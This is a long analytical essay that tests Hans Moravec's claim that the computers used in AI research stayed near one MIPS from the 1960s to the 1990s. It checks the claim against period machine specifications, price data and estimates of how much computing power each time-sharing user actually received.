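# Did AI Research Computers Stay Near One MIPS from the 1960s to the 1990s?

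## The claim that AI computers stayed at one MIPS, and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research began in the 1950s, when a few laboratories programmed the largest computers of the day to play checkers and chess, reason, and translate Russian. Computers in general improved enormously over the following decades, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s, argued that the machines available to AI researchers did not improve with them. He is known for estimating how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and predicting that cheap machines would have that much in the 2020s.

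Moravec claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS during those three decades". MIPS (millions of instructions per second) is a rough measure of processor speed. Here, "the plateau" means the claimed flat stretch at about one MIPS.

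Moravec relied on the plateau to argue that AI's slow start was a poor guide to its future progress. Many long-time AI researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries, because fifty years of work had produced so little. He replied that for thirty of those years the field had "marked time" on hardware no more powerful than an insect's nervous system. If AI laboratories had much faster machines in 1985 than in 1965, something else must explain the slow progress.

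### Machines, speeds and prices

The 1998 article names typical machines for each period. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a web preview of a chapter from his book *Robot*, gives a series of prices in rounder numbers, and almost every step is a factor of ten.

| Period | Machines in the article | Speed in the article | Price in the article | Price in the book preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
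| 1950s | IBM 704 | "a good fraction of a MIPS" | comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | none |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | "a good fraction of a MIPS" | a few million dollars | $10 million |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | just under 1 MIPS | none | $1 million |
| Early 1980s | VAX | 1 MIPS | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Mid to late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about 1 MIPS | about $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | 1 MIPS | $1,000 | a few thousand dollars |

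Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) made the PDP machines and the VAX. The article includes one exception to the 1970s figure. Late in the decade, DEC gave the Stanford AI laboratory a KL-10, which Moravec rates at 1.5 MIPS. The KL-10 was the fastest of three successive PDP-10 processors.

Moravec's explanation is mostly about money. In the 1950s there were few AI centres, and those had the biggest computers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States supported AI moderately, as insurance against another surprise, and this paid for medium-sized machines. Military-related funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam war, and the laboratories worked with ageing equipment through the 1970s. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then many more groups were competing for it. Each time computing became cheaper, AI researchers ended up with more machines of the same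 speed at a lower price apiece, a pattern Moravec calls dilution.

That word covers two different causes. A shrinking total budget would push researchers towards cheaper machines, and so would a constant budget spread over more people. In the preview, Moravec stresses the budget, saying that the money available fell "just as fast" as the cost of computing. The article puts more weight on the growing number of groups. He gives no figures for total spending or the number of machines, so we can't tell from his account how much each cause contributed. He also allows for a third cause, which is that some researchers believed the early machines should have been powerful enough and so would have had less reason to press for faster ones.

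Moravec later retold the story, and his versions differ on where it begins. In the preview, AI research used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but in the article the machines of that decade were "no longer supercomputers". Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, again wrote that AI used supercomputers in the early 1960s, similar to those that weapons physicists used. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, started the plateau earlier. He wrote that, as of 1974, AI's computers had been at 1 MIPS for 20 years and would stay there for another 15, which makes the flat period run from about 1954 to 1989. He also gave the price of mid-1980s workstations as tens of thousands of dollars, not $10,000.

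The speeds also vary. According to captions in the 2000 article, the mainframes that controlled two mobile robots around 1970, Stanford's Cart and SRI's Shakey, did about 250,000 calculations per second. The captions list the KL-10 that ran the Cart's successor program in 1980 at 1 MIPS rather than 1.5. Taken literally, these figures mean that speeds rose four- to sixfold during the plateau.

### The chart and its missing data

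Moravec also drew the plateau as a chart of MIPS by year, with MIPS on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. He titled it "The long stall" in the preview, *The big freeze* (1998) in the book, and *AI's Sudden Boil* in a later slide version. According to a short description attached to the image, AI computers rose from 0.1 to 1 MIPS in 1960, then from 1 MIPS upwards in the 1990s. The flat line therefore starts right after a tenfold rise, so the choice of 1960 as the starting year matters a good deal.

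Chess programs appear on the chart as a separate series of knights, far above the rest, because computer companies lent their best machines to run them. Some of those machines could only play chess. Moravec placed each of these at the speed a general-purpose computer would need to imitate it, so the knights are estimates of equivalent power and are defined differently from the other points.

Readers cannot check those other points against a published list. Moravec linked no data to the chart of AI computers. He did link numerical data to the neighbouring chart in the book, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), which plots the MIPS that $1,000 would buy for 150 computers since 1900. He credited a New York University class with the figures for 1987 to 1994. The source notes to Ray Kurzweil's charts, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, give the address of Moravec's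 data file, "processor.list", but the file was hard to obtain later. AI Impacts' *Computing hardware performance data collections* (2017) reports that Moravec's data page was down.

The economist William Nordhaus started his own history of computer prices from Moravec's data. According to *The Progress of Computing* (2002), the data recorded each machine's addition time, multiplication time, cost, memory, word length and equivalent MIPS. Those entries would not show which AI project used which machine, or in what year. Nordhaus also found "little documentation" behind the numbers and some errors among them, and set out to check everything against original sources.

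### The price arithmetic

Moravec contrasts a hundred-thousandfold growth in "general computer power" with no growth in the power of the computers used for AI. The hundred-thousandfold figure is growth in power per dollar. In his 2000 article, Moravec wrote that the power available at a given price doubled every two years up to 1980 and every 18 months during the 1980s. That makes ten doublings from 1960 to 1980, a factor of 1,024, and six and two-thirds doublings in the 1980s, a factor of about 102. The product is about 104,000.

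Nordhaus's representative machines for 1960 and 1990 give nearly the same answer. The cost of a unit of computing power, in constant dollars, fell by a factor of about 126,000. The machines' power rose only about 540-fold, because the representative computer of 1990 was far cheaper than that of 1960. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* carries a warning that his data appear to be orders of magnitude away from other sources. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a separate estimate that does not draw directly on Moravec's numbers, summarised in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*. They found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, which compounds to about 230,000-fold over thirty years. They also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, so the true figure for 1960 to 1990 should be lower. A hundred-thousandfold gain in computing power per dollar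 is about right.

An AI laboratory's computer should therefore be compared with a 540-fold rise per machine. That gap is still large, but far smaller than a hundred-thousandfold one.

By Moravec's prices, an AI computer cost $10 million at the start of the period and $1,000 at the end. If its speed stayed constant, AI researchers gained a factor of 10,000 in computing power per dollar, while buyers in general gained a factor of 100,000. The simplest explanation for the tenfold difference is that AI computers became faster, since a rise from 0.1 MIPS to 1 MIPS would account for all of it. Adjusting for inflation makes the difference smaller. Nordhaus's price adjustments imply that a dollar in 1960 bought about as much as four dollars in 1990, so the AI machine became some 39,000 times cheaper in constant dollars. Compared with his figure of 126,000, that leaves a difference of about threefold.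 If the starting price was instead $3 million, in line with the article's "a few million dollars", the difference is about elevenfold in constant dollars and over thirtyfold in current ones.

The calculation assumes that AI laboratories got average value for their money, and its starting prices are doubtful. Nordhaus lists the PDP-1 at $110,000 and the PDP-6 at $300,000, far below a few million dollars, though a laboratory may have paid much more after adding memory and other equipment. Moravec's round figures are good enough to rule out the possibility that AI machines kept pace with the gain in computing power per dollar, but too rough to tell whether the machines' power stayed flat or rose ten or even thirty times.

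Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, reported the median power of the computers in his dataset for each decade. Converted into MIPS, the medians were about 0.02 in the 1960s, 0.5 in the 1970s, 1 in the 1980s and 270 in the 1990s. These are only rough guides, because his sample counts models rather than machines in use. By these figures, an AI laboratory with "a good fraction of a MIPS" in the 1960s had a much faster computer than the ordinary buyer, while one with 1 MIPS in the 1980s had a typical machine. This fits Moravec's account that the field lost its privileged access to large machines.

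### What a MIPS measures

A computer's native MIPS is the number of its own instructions, in millions, that it executes per second. A computer that executes 10 million instructions in two seconds runs at 5 MIPS. Each instruction, such as adding two numbers or moving one from place to place, takes a certain number of ticks of the processor's clock. Dividing the clock rate in ticks per second by the average number of ticks per instruction, and then by a million, also gives the native MIPS.

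Native MIPS counts instructions without measuring how much work each one does. Some processors have a complex instruction set, with 200 to 400 instructions, and can do in one instruction what a processor with a reduced set of 30 to 50 does in several. Machines also differ in word length (the number of bits they handle at once), and a 36-bit addition does more work than a 16-bit one. Nordhaus compared the measure to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute.

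By the 1980s, a "MIPS rating" often meant relative MIPS. Engineers timed a test program on a machine and stated its speed as a multiple of a reference machine's, usually DEC's VAX-11/780, which counted as exactly 1. Relative MIPS comes closer to what a user experiences, but it depends on the test program. In a 1988 performance brief preserved by Tech Insider, a computer maker said it did not believe in describing a processor with a single number, but gave one because that seemed to be standard industry practice.

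Neither kind of figure was common when the PDP-1 was new. According to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), MIPS did not come into general use until the 1980s. In the 1960s Kenneth Knight rated computers by combining about 30 characteristics, such as how long each machine took to do various arithmetic operations. Many MIPS figures for early machines were therefore reconstructed later.

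Moravec had a formula of his own for comparing old machines with new ones. As Nordhaus gives it in the 2007 article:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The top line estimates how much information, in bits, one operation can deliver. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The result still has to be scaled to match MIPS. If two machines have identical instruction times and a memory term of 20, but one has 36-bit words and the other 16-bit words, their top lines come to 44 and 34. The formula therefore rates the first machine about 30 per cent faster, although both execute the same number of instructions per second.

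Anders Sandberg raised the problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges in the same journal. Robin Hanson's question about whose computer the claim refers to also appears there. Sandberg called MIPS "very sensitive" to the choice of benchmark and to processor architecture. He thought it probably worked well for similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that it was useful for very different ones. He accepted it for lack of a better measure, with the caveat that the results would be good only to an order of magnitude.

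Moravec answered that he used MIPS as "a convenient common notation". For recent machines, he converted scores from standard suites of test programs into MIPS. He counted one point on SPEC92 as 1 MIPS, one point on SPEC95 as 40 MIPS, and one point on MacBench, a test for Apple computers, as 0.66 MIPS. He argued that the suites exercised calculation and memory fairly and usually agreed with one another to within a factor of two.

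The reply deals with the 1990s. SPEC92 and SPEC95 support his account of the rise after the plateau, but they can't be used to check the speed of a PDP-6 or a PDP-10, where Sandberg's worry about very different machines applies most. A series that joins reconstructed speeds for the 1960s to benchmark scores for the 1990s could easily be wrong by a factor of several at the join. For example, Nordhaus's 2002 appendix rates the VAX-11/780 at 6.4, when it should score 1 by definition.

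Subject to that margin, the same appendix rates the IBM 704 at 0.09 MIPS, the PDP-1 at 0.07, the PDP-6 at 0.17, the PDP-10 of 1968 at 0.66, the KL-10 at 2.3 and the Sun-3 at 2.1. Speed rose about thirtyfold in the 26 years from the PDP-1 to the Sun-3, so the phrase "1 MIPS" may cover a wide range. In Nordhaus's figures, speeds appear to climb steeply in the 1960s and stay flat in the late 1970s and the 1980s. By these ratings, "a good fraction of a MIPS" seems a generous description of the early machines.

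### Whose power, and how much of it

Moravec makes a claim about the power "available to AI programs", but his evidence is the speed of machines. These differ under time-sharing, in which one computer serves many people at once by switching rapidly between their programs. If twenty people are active on a 1 MIPS machine, each gets an average of 0.05 MIPS, the per-user share. If the laboratory then replaces that machine with twenty 1 MIPS workstations, each researcher has twenty times as much power as before, but Moravec's chart shows no change. Moravec was aware of the difference. He recalled researchers in the 1980s who "reveled in the luxury" of their own computers, free of the delays of time-shared machines, but he did not adjust his figures for it.

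The average share can also understate what a program received. A researcher who worked at night, or who was willing to wait, could get far more than a twentieth of the machine. The relevant measure is then the total work one program could do, which is its speed multiplied by its running time. The Cart's 1980 program took five hours to steer the robot across 30 metres. At 1 MIPS, with the computer to itself, it would have executed 18 billion instructions in that time. Running longer could make up for a slow processor in a theorem prover or a learning program, but not in a robot that had to react to its surroundings as they changed.

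The result also depends on which computer is measured. The typical machine is the one on which the median AI researcher of a given year worked. The best available machine is the fastest that any AI project of that year could use for its research. The typical machine's speed can stay flat while the best available machine's speed rises. Moravec conceded that this had happened in chess and thought it likely in oil exploration and intelligence gathering, but he treated all three as exceptions in AI.

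Memory has to be considered separately from speed, because a program that does not fit in a machine's memory cannot run on it at any speed. Moravec held that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, because customers balance their spending between the two. If that ratio had held for AI machines throughout the plateau, their memory would have stayed flat too. But his own example of the Apple Macintosh shows that memory can grow while speed does not. The models that ran at half a MIPS started in 1984 with an eighth of a megabyte and ended with four megabytes, a 32-fold increase. He found the last of these models intolerably slow, but it could hold programs that the first could not.

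Moravec's claim, as he worded it, holds only if the computing power available to one program on the typical machine stayed roughly constant from 1960 to 1990. Constant machine speed is not enough if the number of people sharing each machine fell, because each program would then get a larger share. "Roughly" can allow for some growth, since a tenfold rise over thirty years is 8 per cent a year, compared with 47 per cent a year for a hundred-thousandfold rise.

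For the claim to explain why AI advanced so slowly, as he uses it, the speed of the best available machines must also have stayed nearly flat, outside the exceptions he named, or those machines must have been too awkward to program for their speed to be useful. If some ordinary AI projects had machines tens of times faster than others did and achieved no more with them, then processor speed was not what held the field back. And if memory grew many times over while speed stayed the same, researchers in 1990 could attempt programs that had been impossible in 1960, so the field had not simply stood still.

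## The first machines, 1955 to 1968

Moravec gives the IBM 704, the PDP-1 and the PDP-6 a "good fraction of a MIPS". According to the timings in their manufacturers' manuals, the 704 ran at about 0.04 MIPS, the PDP-1 at about 0.1 and the PDP-6 at about 0.25. The IBM 7090, a transistor machine that Moravec does not mention, came out in 1959 and ran at about 0.2 MIPS.

The speed of all four machines depended mainly on their memory. Each held its programs and data in magnetic cores, small rings that stored one bit apiece, and reading or writing a word took a fixed time called the memory cycle. The processor had to fetch every instruction from memory before executing it, and most instructions needed a second access to fetch a number. The length of the memory cycle therefore gives a good estimate of how many instructions a machine could execute per second.

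### From memory cycle to MIPS

According to IBM's *704 electronic data-processing machine* (1955), the reference manual, the 704's memory cycle lasted 12 microseconds (millionths of a second). An addition took two cycles, one to fetch the instruction and one to fetch the number. The conversion is:

- 2 cycles × 12 microseconds = 24 microseconds per addition
- 1,000,000 ÷ 24 = about 41,700 additions per second
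- 41,700 ÷ 1,000,000 = about 0.042 MIPS

Real programs also contain slower instructions, such as multiplication, and some quicker ones. IBM gave a rate of about 40,000 instructions per second for most problems, which is one twenty-fifth of 1 MIPS. No program could execute more than about 83,000 instructions per second, because each instruction filled one word and the memory delivered at most one word every 12 microseconds. Nordhaus's rating of 0.09 MIPS for the 704 is above that limit, presumably because ratings of his kind are higher for machines with long words and large memories.

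The 7090 was much faster, at 208,000 additions per second, or 4.8 microseconds each, according to IBM's *7090 System Fundamentals* (1959). IBM's *709/7090 General Information Manual* (1960) gives approximate times for one typical problem of 30 seconds on the 704 and 5 seconds on the 7090. Six times the 704's 40,000 instructions per second is 240,000, which agrees fairly well with the addition rate. The 7090 therefore ran at about a fifth of 1 MIPS.

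DEC's first computer, the PDP-1, was smaller and cheaper than either. DEC's *PDP-1 Handbook* (1961) lists a memory cycle of 5 microseconds and an addition time of 10, which works out to 0.1 MIPS. The machine had 18-bit words, half the length of IBM's. It multiplied by running a subroutine, a short program of simpler instructions, which took 325 microseconds on average. The subroutine doesn't lower the native MIPS, but a program that multiplied often would run very slowly. The PDP-1 would complete only about 20,000 arithmetic operations per second with the mix in Moravec's formula, seven additions to each multiplication.

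The PDP-6 is harder to rate because its speed depended on which memory the customer bought. DEC's *PDP-6 Hardware Maintenance* (1965) lists typical core cycles of 2 and 5 microseconds. At two full cycles per instruction, the machine would run at 0.25 MIPS with the faster memory and 0.1 MIPS with the slower. These estimates may be a little low, since the processor could continue as soon as a word arrived, before the cycle finished.

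The machine also had 16 words of much faster memory, with an access time of under half a microsecond. Programmers could copy a short loop there and run it without using core memory. An addition could then take as little as 2.1 microseconds, equivalent to 0.48 MIPS. DEC's *PDP-6 Programming Examples* (1964) shows how to work out when a loop will repeat often enough to save more time than copying it takes. Few whole programs could have fit in 16 words, so 0.25 MIPS is a reasonable figure for ordinary work and 0.5 MIPS is close to the best case.

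### Instructions and useful work

Kenneth Knight's ratings also allow for the time that computers spent waiting for input and output. For *Changes in Computer Performance* (1966), he analysed about 15 million operations from more than 100 scientific problems run on a 704 and a 7090. He weighted each machine's instruction times by how often each kind of operation occurred, then adjusted for input and output and for memory size. He found no way to measure the effect of memory, so he based that adjustment on the opinions of 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people.

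| Machine | Year | Memory cycle (microseconds) | Addition (microseconds) | Approximate native MIPS | Factor short of 1 MIPS | Knight's scientific operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 12 | 24 | 0.04 | 25 | 10,670 |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 0.21 | 5 | 97,350 |
| PDP-1 with magnetic tape | 1960 | 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 4,455 |
| IBM 7094 | 1962 | – | – | 0.38 | 2.7 | 175,900 |
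| PDP-6 with faster cores | 1964 | 2 | about 4 | 0.25 | 4 | not rated |

The native figure for the 7094, an improved 7090, is the roughest in the table. It comes from multiplying the 7090's addition rate by 1.8, the ratio between Knight's ratings of the two machines. Some of that ratio may reflect faster multiplication or better input and output, so 0.38 MIPS could well be too high.

The PDP-1 executed more than twice as many instructions per second as the 704, but Knight gave it less than half the 704's rating because of its short words, slow multiplication, and slow input and output. He rated the same computer at only 167 operations per second when it had paper tape instead of magnetic tape. Slow input and output hardly affects a program that spends an hour searching for a proof, though it matters for one that reads a lot of data. For much AI work, native instructions per second are probably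 the better guide to processor speed, but they overstate the PDP-1's speed on anything that needed long numbers.

McCallum's later table, *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, gives even lower figures. In MIPS relative to the VAX-11/780, it rates the 704 at 0.006, the PDP-1 at 0.003, the 7090 at 0.067 and the 7094 at 0.13. By that measure the 704 falls short of one MIPS by a factor of about 160. These ratings are not independent evidence, because each is the geometric mean of Knight's scientific and commercial ratings, divided by a million. This treats a million of Knight's operations as equal to one second's work on a VAX, although he never tested a VAX. The same table rates the first PDP-10 processor at 0.20 from a different set of measurements, so part of the increase from the 7094 to the PDP-10 may come from the change of source.

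### A rise, then a pause

Native speed rose about fivefold from the 704 to the 7090, in roughly three years. The PDP-6 of 1964 was only slightly faster than the 7090 of 1959, so the speed of AI research computers did level off early, but at about 0.2 MIPS rather than one.

Computer speed rose less steadily for a laboratory that bought its own equipment. The Stanford AI project started in 1963 with a PDP-1, which had half the instruction rate of a 7090. The PDP-6 it received in 1966 was more than twice as fast as the PDP-1, or about as fast as the 7090 IBM had offered in 1959.

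Faster computers were on sale by then, including the Control Data 6600 of 1964, which McCallum rates at 5.36 MIPS, about 40 times the 7094. Even if such ratings are far off, the leading AI laboratories were well behind the fastest machines by the middle of the decade. Moravec's 1998 article is more accurate on this point than his book preview, which refers to $10 million supercomputers. McCallum lists the 7094 at about $2.6 million and the PDP-1 at about $540,000.

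Those cost figures are also uncertain, since the one for the PDP-1 is about five times Nordhaus's. McCallum's prices for these machines match three years of rent calculated from Knight's data, so they include whatever equipment Knight assumed. The amount a buyer paid could also differ from these figures. According to a history of Stanford's computer preserved by the Saildart Archive, a DEC salesman priced some parts of the PDP-6 at a tenth of the proper amount, and Stanford kept the discount.

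### From batch runs to time-sharing

Users of the 704 and 7090 normally worked in batches. They handed in a program on punched cards, and the computer ran it from start to finish before starting the next job. Each program had the entire processor and memory while it ran, but users had to wait between runs, and a single mistyped card could waste a turn. Knight's figures work out at about $270 an hour for a 704 and $370 an hour for a 7090. As late as 1966, another article in the same issue of the magazine *Datamation* advised programmers to check their work at a desk first because computer time still cost so much.

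Time-sharing removed much of the delay by dividing the machine among its users. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1978) describes three systems already running when DEC began designing the PDP-6 in 1963. One was MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which served 32 users on a 7090 and gave each of them room for a program of about 32,000 words, as much memory as the largest 704 had. If all 32 had computed at once, each would have received about 0.0065 MIPS, a sixth of the speed of a 704. That would rarely have happened, because people spend most of their time at a terminal reading and typing. With eight programs active, each would have received 0.026 MIPS, still less than a 704.

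The PDP-1 also let research groups avoid the queue. It occupied 17 square feet and, according to DEC, ran on ordinary mains power without air conditioning, so a group could have one to itself. Memory was the main limit. The basic machine held 4,096 words of 18 bits, a sixteenth of the capacity of a full-size 704, although customers could add up to eight more units of the same size. Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research firm near MIT, shared its PDP-1 among several users by swapping their programs between memory and a magnetic drum. Each swap took 34 milliseconds, long enough for about 3,400 instructions.

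DEC designed the PDP-6 for time-sharing from the start. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had founded AI research at MIT, were among the outside advisers, and the designers wanted the machine to run Lisp well. Lisp, the main programming language of AI, stores information as chains of paired memory addresses. A 36-bit PDP-6 word could hold two 18-bit addresses, so each pair fitted in one word. The machine also had instructions for handling the halves separately. The PDP-6 may therefore have served AI programs better than its instruction rate suggests.

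DEC delivered the first PDP-6 in 1964. It built only about 23, and most went to physics laboratories, universities and companies that sold computer time. Budne's *DEC PDP-6 Serial numbers* lists one at the AI group of Project MAC, MIT's large time-sharing programme, and one at Stanford's AI laboratory. These two groups were important, but AI researchers elsewhere did not typically use a PDP-6 in the 1960s.

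Stanford's PDP-6 passed its acceptance test on 6 June 1966. It had 65,536 words of memory, eight Teletype terminals and no disks. Users kept their programs on small reels of tape, and reserved tape drives and memory with an invented currency. Eight people sharing the machine equally would each have had about 0.03 MIPS and 8,192 words. A program running alone would have had 0.25 MIPS and about 0.3 megabytes, close to Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS. The rule fits the other machines less well. The largest 704 had nearly four megabytes per MIPS, and the basic PDP-1 had less than 0.1 megabytes per MIPS.

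A shared processor could also fail at tasks it was fast enough to handle when running nothing else. DEC's original time-sharing program for the PDP-6 ran each job for half a second in turn, so with eight jobs, each would wait three and a half seconds between turns. The humorous history in the Saildart Archive, which Lester Earnest of the laboratory says he wrote, gives an example from an open house three months after the computer arrived. The staff had programmed a robot arm to serve punch and got it working the night before, when nobody else was using the machine. At the party, other programs delayed the one controlling the arm, which failed to stop at the right height and poured the punch over itself. The laboratory later added a way to guarantee a program prompt service, at first so that people could play the video game Spacewar.

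### Three game-playing programs

Arthur Samuel worked at IBM and ran his checkers program on one of the company's 704s. The program learned by adjusting the weights it gave to different features of a position. Samuel reported in 1959 that in eight to ten hours of machine time it could learn to play better than he did. At 40,000 instructions per second, a 704 would execute about 1.4 billion instructions in ten hours. A 1 MIPS computer could have executed them in 24 minutes. At Knight's rates, the ten hours would have cost an outside customer around $2,700.

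Alex Bernstein's chess program, also on IBM's 704, needed about eight minutes for a move. It considered seven plausible moves at each turn and searched four turns ahead, counting both players, which produces 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions. The 704 executed about 19 million instructions in that time, or roughly 8,000 per final position. At 1 MIPS the program would have chosen a move in under 20 seconds.

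Richard Greenblatt's chess program, written for MIT's PDP-6, entered tournaments against human players in 1967. Moravec estimates that chess programs on general-purpose computers use about 16,000 instructions per position examined. At 0.25 MIPS, the PDP-6 could therefore examine about 16 positions per second, or 2,800 in three minutes, compared with 11,000 for a 1 MIPS machine. Bernstein's program used about half that many instructions per position, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two. By the same estimate, Bernstein's 704 could examine only two or three positions per second, about a sixth as many as the PDP-6.

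Samuel could make up for a slow processor by letting his program play overnight. Greenblatt had a much harder time making up for a lack of speed, because a chess program in a tournament had to move before its time ran out.

### What a lower starting value does to the plateau

If AI computers began at 0.05 MIPS in 1960 and reached 1 MIPS in 1990, their speed rose twentyfold. That is 10.5 per cent a year, or a doubling about every seven years. If they began at 0.25 MIPS, their speed rose fourfold, or 4.7 per cent a year. Both rates are well below the 23 per cent a year implied by Nordhaus's 540-fold increase in the power of representative computers.

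The lower figure suits 1960 better, because many researchers still depended on 704s and the PDP-6 did not exist. The higher figure fits MIT and Stanford in the mid-1960s. Much of the twentyfold rise therefore came in the first few years, and a flat line could begin around 1965 at the earliest, at a quarter of the level Moravec gives. The description of his chart has a rise from 0.1 to 1 MIPS in 1960. Its starting level is about right, but the rise is too early and too large. In his 2004 version, AI had 1 MIPS from the mid-1950s, which is 25 times the speed of the 704.

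The first AI programs had even less computing power than he claimed, which supports his argument by making their modest results easier to excuse. But it also weakens his argument that speeds stayed flat, because researchers in 1990 would have had four to twenty times as much speed as their predecessors, and more if they no longer had to share a machine. Someone who moved from CTSS with eight active programs to a personal 1 MIPS workstation would have had nearly 40 times as much speed.

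## Sharing a PDP-10, 1968 to 1980

The PDP-10, which DEC developed from the PDP-6, was the standard computer for AI research in the 1970s. Its first processor, the KA-10, ran at about 0.4 MIPS, and its third, the KL-10, ran at about 1.8. Moravec's figure of just under 1 MIPS is between these, but it is for the whole machine, which many people shared. During the working day, one user's program typically got between 0.04 and 0.15 MIPS. A program running alone at night was four to ten times as fast.

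### The three processors

DEC's own history of the family, by Bell and colleagues, gives an average speed for each processor:

| Processor | First delivery | Average MIPS | Speed relative to the KA-10 | Price of the processor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-6 | June 1964 | 0.25 | 0.7 | $120,000 |
| KA-10 | September 1967 | 0.38 | 1 | $150,000 |
| KI-10 | May 1972 | 0.72 | 1.9 | $200,000 |
| KL-10 | June 1975 | 1.8 | 4.7 | $250,000 |

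"Just under 1 MIPS" fits the KI-10 fairly well but overstates the KA-10 by a factor of about two and a half. Moravec's 1.5 MIPS for Stanford's KL-10 is a little low. His two figures make the KL-10 less than twice as fast as its predecessor, but people who knew both machines put the ratio much higher. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, estimated in 1976 that a KL-10 would cut a calculation from 160,000 seconds to 32,000, a factor of five. Bell and colleagues gave almost the same ratio for ordinary programs. At that ratio, a speed of 1.5 MIPS for the KL-10 would put the KA-10 at about 0.3 MIPS, while just under 1 MIPS for the KA-10 would put the KL-10 at more than 4.

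Moravec seems to have accepted the larger ratio at the time. A chart of computing power in his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1976, revised 1978) shows the KL-10 as four or five times as powerful as the KA-10. The ratio is approximate because he drew the chart in typed characters, with three rows to each factor of ten.

SUMEX, a computer centre at Stanford's medical school, ran a KI-10 for medical AI projects across the United States. According to SUMEX's *Annual Report* (1975), the hardware was about twice as fast as a KA-10, but only 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast under the centre's operating system. DEC had left out of the KI-10 some of the circuits that managed memory on modified KA-10s, so software had to do their work. SUMEX's KI-10 therefore ran at about 0.57 to 0.68 MIPS.

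DEC kept the price of a PDP-10 system roughly constant and used each improvement in electronics to make the next model faster. Bell and colleagues wrote that the company never examined the alternative of selling the same speed for less. From the PDP-6 to the KL-10, speed rose about sevenfold in eleven years, or 20 per cent a year, close to the 23 per cent a year of Nordhaus's representative computers. Moravec's dilution, in which AI researchers got more machines of the same speed at lower prices, therefore describes the PDP-10 family poorly. A laboratory that bought every new model would nearly have kept pace with computers in general.

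Few laboratories could do that. According to SailDart's *Hardware*, an online history of the Stanford AI laboratory's computer, the laboratory moved from a PDP-6 to a KA-10 and then to a KL-10. Its main computer in 1974 was still a KA-10, two years after the KI-10 came out. In his 1978 revision, Moravec called the KA-10 the standard machine "until very recently". The typical machine therefore stayed at one speed, 0.38 MIPS, for most of a decade.

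SUMEX's accounts show why upgrading was difficult. In 1975 the centre expected to replace its KI-10 with a KL-10 for about $150,000. A year later, SUMEX (1976) reported that DEC would sell the KL-10 only as part of a complete system, with new disks, tape drives and terminal connections, and that the net cost had risen above $500,000. The centre instead bought a second KI-10, which let it run two programs at once but did not make either program run faster.

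The processor was also a fairly small part of the cost. The purchases SUMEX listed in 1975 add up to about $970,000, close to Moravec's price of $1 million for an AI computer of the 1970s. The KI-10 processor cost $178,500, while 262,144 words (1.2 megabytes) of core memory cost about $289,000.

### Moravec's estimate of a user's share

Moravec estimated the per-user share himself in 1976. He wanted to compare computers with animal nervous systems, which do not execute instructions, so he needed a measure that would apply to both. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, took one from information theory and called it compute power:

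compute power = log₂(N) ÷ t

N is the number of states a machine could enter next, if all are equally likely, and t is the time the machine takes to change state. The result is in bits per second. Doubling a machine's speed doubles its score, but a machine whose next state is completely predictable scores zero at any speed.

For the KA-10, the calculation goes as follows:

1. An instruction can be one of about 32 kinds (2⁵). It can use any of 16 accumulators (2⁴), the fast registers that hold the numbers in use, and any of 262,144 memory locations (2¹⁸). That makes 2²⁷ combinations, worth 27 bits.
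2. At one instruction per microsecond, the machine produces 27 million bits per second.
3. Many sequences of instructions give the same result in a different order. Moravec assumed for simplicity that order never mattered, and divided the number of possible outcomes after a million instructions by the number of ways to arrange them, which is 1,000,000 factorial. In bits, this means subtracting 18.5 million, which leaves 8.5 million.
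4. New data arriving from a disk could add up to about a million bits per second. The total is a little under 10 million, or 10⁷.

One instruction per microsecond is 1 MIPS, 2.6 times DEC's average for this processor. Moravec gave no timings to support the 1 MIPS figure. He called it rough and described the 27 million as an extreme upper bound that only the most efficient possible code could reach, so a generous round number suited his purpose. At DEC's 380,000 instructions per second, the same calculation gives about 10.3 million bits per second before the correction for order and 3.8 million after it.

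The difference hardly affected Moravec's argument in 1976 that the human brain was about a million times more powerful than a KA-10, but it matters for a claim that AI computers ran at 1 MIPS. The level of the plateau on his later chart may well come from this convenient assumption.

Moravec then estimated how much of the machine's computing power one person could use, dividing by ten at each step. The table adds the equivalent speeds, starting from 0.38 MIPS for the whole KA-10.

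| Situation | Moravec's estimate (bits per second) | Equivalent MIPS | Factor short of 1 MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine, best possible code | at most 10⁷ | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| One user under time-sharing | about 10⁶ | 0.038 | 26 |
| The same user, with a compiled high-level language | about 10⁵ | 0.0038 | 260 |
| The same user, with an interpreter | about 10⁴ | 0.00038 | 2,600 |

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions before it runs, while an interpreter works through the program's statements one at a time as it runs. Moravec used his measure to explain both losses. Compilers and interpreters produce stock sequences of instructions for each kind of statement, so the machine's behaviour is more predictable than with carefully written machine code.

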